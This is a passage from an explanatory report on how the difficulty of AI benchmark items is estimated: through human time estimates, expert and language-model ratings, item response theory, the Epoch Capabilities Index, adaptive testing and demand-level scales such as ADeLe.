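Exam boards can do something similar by giving judges a few items with known success rates for comparison. In one trial, the judges' average ratings correlated with the items' actual difficulty at 0.65 to 0.73, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The judges ordered the items fairly well, but their ratings could still have been too high or too low overall, because adding 20 points to every rating would leave the correlation unchanged.

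Training can make judges apply the same definition of difficulty, which matters if one developer pictures a newcomer to the code and another pictures its maintainer. Averaging several judges' ratings then reduces the error from their remaining disagreement. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of judges, so four judges halve it. But averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge has forgotten what beginners struggle with, even the average of 50 ratings will underestimate how hard a task is for a beginner.

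This suggests combining expert ratings with a small human baseline. An evaluator could measure people's performance on 30 of 300 tasks, compare the results with the experts' ratings, and correct the ratings of the other 270 for any consistent error. The correction would work only if the 30 tasks resemble the rest. In AI evaluations they often don't, because evaluators measure people on the short tasks and rely on expert judgment for the long ones.

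### Noise in METR's task lengths

In March 2026, METR compared its researchers' estimates of task length with times measured later for the same tasks. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. That is a wide margin, since estimates for a two-hour task could range from 30 minutes to eight hours.

Measured times are noisy as well, because baseliners differ in skill and luck. METR infers from the spread of times on the same task that about 80% of individual successful attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. It models the error as a random multiplier whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one measured attempt and 1.05 for one estimate. Taking the geometric mean of n attempts reduces the standard deviation of the log error to 0.78/√n, so with three attempts, 80% of results should be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length.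 One measured attempt is therefore almost as precise as the geometric mean of two independent estimates.

If developers' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified are as noisy as those of METR's researchers, one developer would put a 30-minute problem in the correct band (15 minutes to an hour) only about half the time. Averaging three independent estimates would raise that to about three-quarters.

Random errors in task lengths don't cancel out in a time horizon. Some of the tasks at the top of METR's list really are the longest, but others are there because somebody overestimated their length. An agent that solves an eight-hour task estimated at 20 hours gets credit for 20, which makes the 50% horizon too long for agents near the top of the range.

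Errors in labelling how long tasks take tend to make the 80% horizon too short. If a task labelled as one hour really takes four, an agent's failure on it lowers the success rate METR measures for one-hour tasks. Errors in the other direction can't make up for this, because an agent that already solves most one-hour tasks has little room to do better on one that really takes 15 minutes.

To estimate the size of these effects, METR added further random errors to the task lengths and fitted its success curve again, with 200 altered datasets for each amount of noise. It then extended the relationship backwards to estimate what the horizons would be without any noise. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, were as follows:

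| Horizon | Original estimate | Adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 12 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| 80% success | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |

The method is rough. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Overall, METR guesses that a correction would lower the 50% horizon for leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. For the 80% horizon, METR suggests that a correction would raise it by about 20%, with a range from zero to 50%.

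In a simpler check, METR capped every task's length at eight hours because several of the longer tasks probably take at least that long. The effect was smaller, with recent models' 50% horizons falling by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of task length cannot be the only reason for the long horizons.

For models older than Claude Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the 50% horizon. If noise inflates only the newest results, it also makes recent progress look faster than it was. Adding longer tasks postpones the problem until models approach the new upper limit of the scale.

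METR's adjustment deals only with random error, but estimates may also be consistently too high or too low. Familiarity with the task seems to matter. In one experiment, students who had never made origami rabbits predicted that making three would take a median of 20 minutes, and it took them 11. Students who estimated after making the rabbits thought they had taken 10 minutes when they had taken 13.5. An engineer might likewise overestimate an unfamiliar kind of task and underestimate a routine one. METR can check for this bias where it has both estimates and measured times, but not on tasks that nobody has finished, where estimates are needed most.

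### Language models as raters

Language models can rate the difficulty of thousands of items in a few hours, which would make expert-style ratings available for almost any benchmark. Researchers have checked the accuracy of these ratings against real students' results.

Four chatbots, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, rated the difficulty of 32 arithmetic items from 1 to 100, five times each. The items came from a test that 770 Indonesian undergraduates had taken. The chatbots' ratings had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.70 with the items' difficulty for the students, a measure that compares only the order of the items. All four chatbots therefore ranked the items by difficulty reasonably well.

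The chatbots' difficulty ratings were much less accurate for fractions. Only 34% of the students could divide 100 by ½, and a common wrong answer was 50, apparently because students believed that division always makes a number smaller. Fewer than half could subtract 3/5 from 2/3, yet the chatbots gave that item an average difficulty of 14.5 out of 100. The researchers think the chatbots rate an item by how early schools teach it and don't account for misconceptions that students keep into adulthood. Human experts overlook these misconceptions in much the same way.

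Another comparison included human raters. Four AI models and two people rated 20 reading-comprehension items from an English test with 2,019 test-takers. The rank correlations with the actual results were:

| Rater | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 |
| Human rater 2 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.41 |
| Human rater 1 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.19 |

Twenty items are too few to rank the raters with confidence. A correlation of 0.52 from a sample of this size is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8. But all six raters judged the items to be easier than they were. The best model, Claude, missed the true success rate by an average of 16 percentage points.

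Larger tests have given weaker results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 models on about 4,200 items from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge reading test, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models were given the correct answers, so they only had to judge difficulty. The average rank correlation between their estimates and student results was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best overall with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34, so a better problem solver is not necessarily a better judge of difficulty. The models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

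Li and colleagues also tried some of the remedies that people use. Averaging the ratings of several models helped little, because the models agreed with each other more than with the students, and the weaker models' ratings made the average less accurate. Asking a model to imagine a weak, average or strong student had inconsistent effects. Averaging a model's ordinary rating with its ratings in these roles worked better, raising the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

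The ratings aren't a good guide to what is hard for the models themselves either. Li and colleagues found that a model's difficulty ratings were hardly better than chance at predicting which items it would get wrong. A benchmark builder who asks a language model to label items as easy or hard may therefore get labels that don't reflect difficulty very well for either people or AI systems.

Language models can predict difficulty better if they first learn from real students' answers. *SMART* (2025) trains a language model to answer open-ended questions as a student of a given ability would, using an item response model as a guide to which answers are likely. The simulated students produce thousands of answers, another language model marks them, and the researchers calculate each item's difficulty from the marks. The method predicted difficulty better than other methods on two sets of real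 student responses. It can cover items that no student has seen, but researchers must test real students first.

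## AI systems' own results as the anchor: item response theory

Human completion times and expert ratings take effort to collect, and both describe difficulty for people. An evaluator who has run AI models on a benchmark already has a record of which items each model got right. Item response theory (IRT) uses this record to estimate a difficulty for every item and an ability for every model.

Using AI systems' own results adds no data collection costs, because evaluations already produce them and there is no need to recruit human baseliners. The results can also be plentiful. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimates the difficulty of MMLU questions from the answers of about 1,000 models, and few evaluators could pay 1,000 people to answer 14,000 questions. The main advantage is that the estimates reflect difficulty for the kind of system under test. If models struggle with a sum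 that schoolchildren find easy, the sum gets a high difficulty, regardless of what a teacher would have predicted.

The main practical obstacle is that many developers publish only average scores. To address this, Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of item-level results.

Psychometricians developed IRT for human tests in the 1950s and 1960s. In 2016, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied it to classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. They treated the classifiers as test-takers and the examples as items. Work on language models uses the same approach.

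### The one-parameter model

Suppose that each AI model has a strength S, each item has a resistance R, and the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are S/R. A model that is twice as strong then has twice the odds on every item. If we write S as exp(ability) and R as exp(difficulty), the odds become exp(ability − difficulty). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of success:

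P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model, because each item has only one parameter, its difficulty. An AI system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that anyone who ranks models by total score is already relying on the Rasch formula. If the total contains everything a test can reveal about ability, it cannot matter which items a model solved, so solving item 1 and failing item 2 must be as good a sign of ability as the reverse. That is possible only if the odds of solving item 1 are the same multiple of the odds of solving item 2 for every model, which leads to the Rasch formula.

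An invented example shows how the fitting works. Three models attempt four items, and the table gives each result alongside the chance of success that the fitted formula predicts.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong (40%) | right (40%) | wrong (10%) | wrong (10%) | 1 |
| B | right (71%) | wrong (71%) | wrong (29%) | right (29%) | 2 |
| C | right (90%) | right (90%) | right (60%) | wrong (60%) | 3 |
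| Models that solved it | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The best fit makes every expected total match the actual one. Model B solved half the items, and the totals are symmetric around it, so we can set B's ability to 0, A's to −t and C's to t. Items 1 and 2 then have difficulty −d, and items 3 and 4 have difficulty d. Only t = 1.29 and d = 0.87 make all the totals match. Model C, for example, has an expected score of 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 3.

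Items 3 and 4 have the same difficulty, although only the strongest model solved item 3 and only the middle one solved item 4. When every model attempts every item, the one-parameter model ranks items in the same order as their success rates. It becomes more useful when some models haven't attempted some items. Suppose only A and B attempt a fifth item, only B and C attempt a sixth, and exactly one of the two models solves each item. Both items have a success rate of 50%, but if we keep the three models' abilities fixed, the fifth item's difficulty is −0.65 and the sixth's is 0.65, because stronger models attempted the sixth.

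If no model solves an item, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Researchers either drop such items or add a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, to keep the estimate finite. If they add a prior, the estimated difficulty of an unsolved item depends heavily on it.

### Discrimination and guessing

Item 4 is odd because the strongest model failed it and a weaker one solved it. With only three models this could easily be luck, but some items really do separate strong models from weak ones better than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

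P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of success if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, and an 88% chance if a is 2. One unit below, the chances are 38% and 12%. A model's result on an item with low discrimination is therefore weak evidence of whether its ability is above or below the item's difficulty.

The discrimination parameter seems to be worth including. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted IRT models to 192 language models' responses on eight safety benchmarks, counting safe responses as correct. Discrimination varied about tenfold between items within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption that items discriminate equally on all eight.

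A third parameter can allow for random guessing, which succeeds 25% of the time on a question with four options. A fourth can set a ceiling below 100%, for items that even very able models sometimes fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found little benefit from either. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted all four parameters to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0, and the paper concludes that even the hardest items are too easy for top models. That conclusion may be too strong, because a four-parameter fit can account for a top model's failure by lowering the item's ceiling instead of raising its difficulty. Top models don't reliably solve items with low ceilings, even when the estimated difficulty is low.

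### Why the scale floats

The one-parameter formula depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions, so the data can't determine where zero belongs, and the analyst has to choose. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) makes the usual choice, setting the mean ability of the tested models to zero, and can then calculate an item's difficulty directly from its average score.

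Setting the models' mean ability to zero makes every item's difficulty depend on which models were tested. If three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1 and we drop the weakest, the other two have a mean of 0.5. We must then subtract 0.5 from every ability and every item difficulty to bring the mean back to zero.

| | All three models | Without the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | −1, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
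| Difficulty of an easy item | −1 | −1.5 |
| Difficulty of a hard item | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strongest model's chance on the hard item | 50% | 50% |

Every item's difficulty has fallen by 0.5, although the items and the predictions haven't changed. The same drift occurs whenever evaluators replace old models with stronger ones.

In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary as well. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations leaves every prediction unchanged, so the analyst must fix the unit, for example by setting the spread of abilities to 1.

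### Linking tests through shared items

Two groups that each set their own models' mean ability to zero cannot compare their results directly, but they can convert one scale to the other if their tests share some items. Psychometricians call this linking. Suppose three shared items have difficulties of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 on the first group's scale and −0.7, 0.1 and 0.9 on the second's. The differences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.8. Adding 0.8 to every difficulty and ability from the second group converts it to the first group's scale, so a model with an ability of 0.5 on the second scale has an ability of 1.3 on the first. Models that took both tests can provide the link in the same way.

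Linking assumes that the shared items are equally hard in both studies. If the items leaked into training data between the studies, the newer models would do unusually well on them, and the shift would be too large. All the newer models would then look more capable than they are.

Linking two scales also requires enough overlap in their data. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, describes how Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's data overlaps so little with the public data that scores on the internal index can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

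### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats whole benchmarks as if they were items. In the version that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so we can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

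The results did not depend much on those choices. Using other benchmarks as the zero point changed the estimates very little. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with some benchmarks randomly left out, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results between 0.43 and 0.64.

When the fit uses averages, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. Ho and colleagues accepted this drawback because item-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

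Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses the same formula but estimates a range of plausible values for each model and benchmark. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. After the fit, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Two benchmarks show what the slope does. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

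| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply, while WeirdML continues to distinguish models over a wider range.

The two reference models' scores have no uncertainty because they define the scale. One index point is a twentieth of the gap between them. If new benchmarks showed that GPT-5 was further ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the old ones suggested, the gaps between other models would shrink in index points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score can shift slightly when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested the model, and that the reference points themselves may change.

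### Adaptive testing

Once item difficulties are known, an evaluator no longer needs to give every item to every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fewer than 10% of a benchmark's items determined most of the ranking.

Items are most useful for estimating an AI model's ability when it has about a 50% chance of solving them. In the two-parameter IRT model, an item provides a²P(1 − P) of information about ability, where a is the item's discrimination and P is the AI model's chance of success. When a is 1, this is 0.25 at P = 50% but only about 0.01 at P = 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3, a common target, takes 45 items at P = 50% or more than 1,100 at P = 99%. Only 12 items at P = 50%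 are needed if a is 2.

*Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS Lab, describes computerized adaptive testing. The program picks the most informative item for the current estimate of the model's ability, gives it to the model, and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

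Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to language models at successive stages of training. They estimated item difficulty and discrimination for six benchmarks from the results of 102 other models, then compared adaptive testing with accuracy on randomly chosen items. In the table below, rank error is the average distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on a different benchmark of the same ability, and fluctuation is how much results jump from one training stage to the next.

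| Items per benchmark | Rank error, random | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

On MMLU, adaptive testing gave more valid and more stable results than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many items. Part of the improvement came from the scoring. With ten random items, replacing accuracy with an IRT ability estimate reduced the rank error from 20.0 to 14.1. The gain in stability came mainly from better item selection. Lovish Madaan and colleagues had earlier written of a "false promise" because IRT-based methods made results fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this problem for methods that give every model the same items, but not for adaptive ones.

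For safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of at least 80% wherever a shortened test could closely reproduce the full ranking, and up to 99.9% on one benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report savings of 97 to 99% for several benchmarks, using about ten adaptive items each. But these savings are relative to the full benchmark, and ten random items would save just as much. The advantage of adaptive selection is its accuracy. With ten items, its error was 18 to 34% lower than random selection's on three benchmarks, but with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

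IRT can also separate models that have almost the same high score. On one set of 1,000 harmful prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but Spagliardi and colleagues' ability estimates for those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 95.7% on this set gives 43 unsafe responses, while one that scores 99.9% gives only one. The highest estimates depend on only a few prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

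Adaptive testing works only on items that other models have already attempted, unless evaluators can predict difficulty from the text of the task. It also works poorly for a model that is better than all the earlier ones. The program soon reaches the items that no earlier model solved, and their estimated difficulties are all about the same, at the top of the scale, so the estimates don't show which items are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly with new models' results.

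### Faulty items look hard

If an item's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, and IRT may give the item a high difficulty. Grading programs can also reject correct answers. For one question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Errors like these can change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid, and that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after other researchers revised the benchmark.

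The table of results can also help find faulty items. If the one-parameter model is right, AI models that solve one item should be more likely to solve any other, and should tend to have higher total scores. An item that breaks this pattern is suspect. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how badly they fit this pattern and had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. One safety prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread the numeral seven as three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

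Adaptive testing avoids many faulty items without anyone looking for them, because faulty items tend to have low discrimination and the program rarely selects items with low discrimination. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

However, this method can't distinguish a broken item that no model can pass from a valid item that is too hard for all of them. If every model fails an item, the results for that item don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. A human expert has to check the hardest items, which are the ones a forecaster most needs to be sound.

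### A small, similar and changing set of models

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while many AI benchmarks have results from fewer than 100 models. To test the effect of having so few, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured their discrimination in the other. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, these items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination. With priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the figures were 68% and 76%.

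The models also resemble each other, because many share training data or descend from the same original. The 1,000 models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* reduce to 869 distinct versions and 50 combinations of model family and size. Related models tend to fail the same items, so the estimated difficulties describe that particular mix of models. The paper describes the overlap as harmless for estimating item difficulty, but this is true only of the estimates' precision. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations and updating the set every quarter.

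The best evidence that difficulty estimates are stable comes from *RIDE* (2025), which estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics items from the results of 35 models, then repeated the estimate with up to five more models. The order of the items hardly changed. Adding five models is a mild test, though, compared with replacing most of the set within a year.

Changing the language affects item difficulty much more. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the difficulty of the same items in different languages and found average rank correlations of only about 0.47 to 0.48 in the two-parameter model. Within each language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so random error does not explain the low correlations. An item that is hard in one language can be fairly easy in another, so evaluators should not reuse difficulties from an English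 test for its translations.

### More than one ability

The formulas so far give each model a single ability, which is clearly too simple for safety benchmarks. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between models' abilities across eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. On a single scale, a prompt could look difficult mainly because it requires the opposite tendency from most other prompts.

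General capability comes closer to a single dimension. Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But its errors had a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which relies on images.

Adding dimensions requires more data and doesn't always help. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they added dimensions than with one ability per benchmark. The case for several dimensions is stronger if the scale also includes people. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put people and AI models on one axis, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Its version of the index has four axes.

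### Units without a human meaning

An IRT scale also lacks an obvious unit. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is, in theory, as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues instead that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ.

Ho and colleagues' own checks give the objection some support. They replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. Yet the two curves imply different distances between models. With the straight line, a rise from 85% to 95% on a given benchmark counts the same as one from 50% to 60%, but with the S-shaped curve it counts three times as much. We can't tell from the scores alone which is right, so a claim that progress has sped up may depend partly on the choice of curve.

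One answer is to convert the scale into human time. Ho and colleagues could do this because their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's estimate at the time of 2 hours 17 minutes. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But any errors in METR's task lengths, some of which are estimates, carry over into the converted horizons.

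## Features of the task as the anchor

Item response theory ties difficulty to the AI models that took the test, so the scale changes when the models change. A scale based on features of the task itself would not depend on which models were tested. For example, adding two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 20 column sums, plus carrying, regardless of who attempts it.

An evaluator can state a demand like this before running any tests, which is useful for tasks that take weeks or that every current system fails. The figure also has no upper limit. Nobody could add two numbers of a million digits each by hand without a mistake, but that sum has 50,000 times as many columns as a sum of two 20-digit numbers.

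### Countable features

Counting works best when a task repeats one operation. Romero and colleagues cite earlier tests on additions and anagrams, in which language models' success followed an ordinary S-shaped curve as the problems got harder by a simple measure. An evaluator can also generate new problems at every length, so models can't have memorized the answers.

Even in arithmetic, though, the difficulty added by each digit varies. The sum 2,000,000 + 3,000,000 has seven columns, but a child can do it. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. If a model can run code, the number of digits hardly affects the difficulty.

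Counts of different features, like other criterion-referenced scales, lack a common unit, so we can't use them to tell whether adding 12-digit numbers is harder than solving an eight-letter anagram. Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating a reasoning scale by adding steps to generated problems, but rejected the idea because each such scale would be too narrow and would have its own unit. Many tasks, such as judging a legal argument, also have no obvious feature to count.

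### Counting features of software repairs

Software tasks have more features that evaluators can count. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 repair tasks from 1,553 code repositories, most of them in Python. An agent using the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted each task about five times. It solved half of the tasks on every attempt and a third on none.

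Al-Haque and Johnson used 54 features of the correct fix, the repository and the wording of the request, mainly to predict whether the agent solved a task at least once. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved task gets a higher predicted success than a randomly chosen unsolved one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
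| Wording of the request | 0.599 |
| Repository | 0.839 |
| Correct fix | 0.846 |
| Correct fix and repository | 0.861 |
| All three | 0.863 |

The three most important features were the number of lines the fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits, and the average distance between those places, followed by the number of top-level folders in the repository. Higher values of all four were associated with failure. Wording mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. When Al-Haque and Johnson tried to predict the agent's exact success rate on each task, the features explained 41% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, since the agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 18% of the tasks.

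The best predictors are unavailable for tasks that nobody has solved. For example, an evaluator can count the edits in a correct fix only after somebody has written one.

Repository features are available in advance and do almost as well, but the test may have overstated their performance. Al-Haque and Johnson split the data by task rather than by repository, so most test tasks probably came from repositories that also supplied training tasks. A predictor that can identify a repository by its size and folders could reuse the agent's success rate on that repository's training tasks. Holding out whole repositories would show how well the method works on an unfamiliar project.

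### How ADeLe rates an item

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, uses written descriptions instead of counts. Zhou and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, which supplies the figures here, and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. It has 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | attention and search, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing the limits of one's knowledge, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
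| Knowledge | applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, everyday life |
| Other sources of difficulty | atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online), volume (how long the work takes) |

Each scale's rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with three example items per level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. A separate volume scale accounts for length, so putting ten simple additions in one exercise raises its volume rating but not its quantitative reasoning rating.

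One item in the collection is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. Three of its 18 ratings are:

| Scale | Level |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine | 5 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 |
| Understanding other minds | 0 |

The item is hard because it requires medical knowledge; the arithmetic is fairly easy. A model with an ability of 3 in applied sciences and 5 in quantitative reasoning would probably fail it, even with a calculator.

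OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each item on each scale. It received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and chose a level. This produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had three people rate each of 50 items per scale, then settle their differences by discussion or majority vote. On their agreement index, 1 means identical ratings and 0 means as much spread as random ratings. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the three people before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings.

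However, the index is lenient. By the standard formula, two raters who always differed by one level on a six-level scale would still score 0.83. The five raters were also authors on the paper, and outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less.

### From demand levels to abilities

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to plot a success curve for each model on each scale. Few items make only one kind of demand, so they kept an item at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, only if none of its other demands was above 3. The medical item therefore counts towards the curve for applied sciences but not the one for quantitative reasoning, because failing it would be weak evidence about a model's arithmetic.

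The results for 15 models showed separate strengths that an average score would have combined. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at identifying relevant information.

Ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

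The ability estimates are least reliable for the best models. The collection has few items at level 5, and these models still solved many of them, so their curves fall to 50% success at levels beyond most of the data. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20, and ability estimates above 5 depend partly on that assumption. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, so the collection would be even less informative about current models.

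### Predicting success on new items

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict success on an item from its 18 demand levels and the chance of guessing its answer. They compared this with two programs that used the item's text. One was a small language model they trained to make the same prediction, and the other used averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing word meanings. The table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

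| Test items | Demand levels | Trained language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted success no better than the trained language model. They did better on new benchmarks, probably because the text-based programs had learned cues that no longer applied. Their predicted success rates on these benchmarks were also more accurate, with an average error of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

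Predictions on new benchmarks were more accurate for some models than for others, with an AUC of 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which means a predictor has few failures by strong models to train on.

Much of the predictive power came from features that have little to do with reasoning or knowledge. Using only atypicality, volume and the chance of guessing, the program still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. An item's success rate can depend heavily on how unusual, long or guessable the item is, and Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers control for all three.

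*Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the scales to select small subsets of benchmarks. Unlike adaptive testing with IRT, this method can select items that no model has attempted.

### Predicting difficulty for agents

Predicting difficulty in advance would be most valuable for agents, since a single attempt at a long task can take hours. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (a rollout is one complete attempt by an agent), Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, in areas from programming to web navigation. Their target was the one-parameter IRT difficulty, estimated from the results of 497 agents and rescaled within each benchmark so that knowing one benchmark is harder than another doesn't help a predictor.

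Krsteski and Meyer's most useful kind of feature was entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. If p is the probability of each possible next word, entropy is −Σ p log p. It is 0.69 when two words are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then measured a smaller model's entropy at every point in that text.

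| Features used | Rank correlation, familiar benchmarks | Rank correlation, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Numerical summary of the reasoning's meaning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

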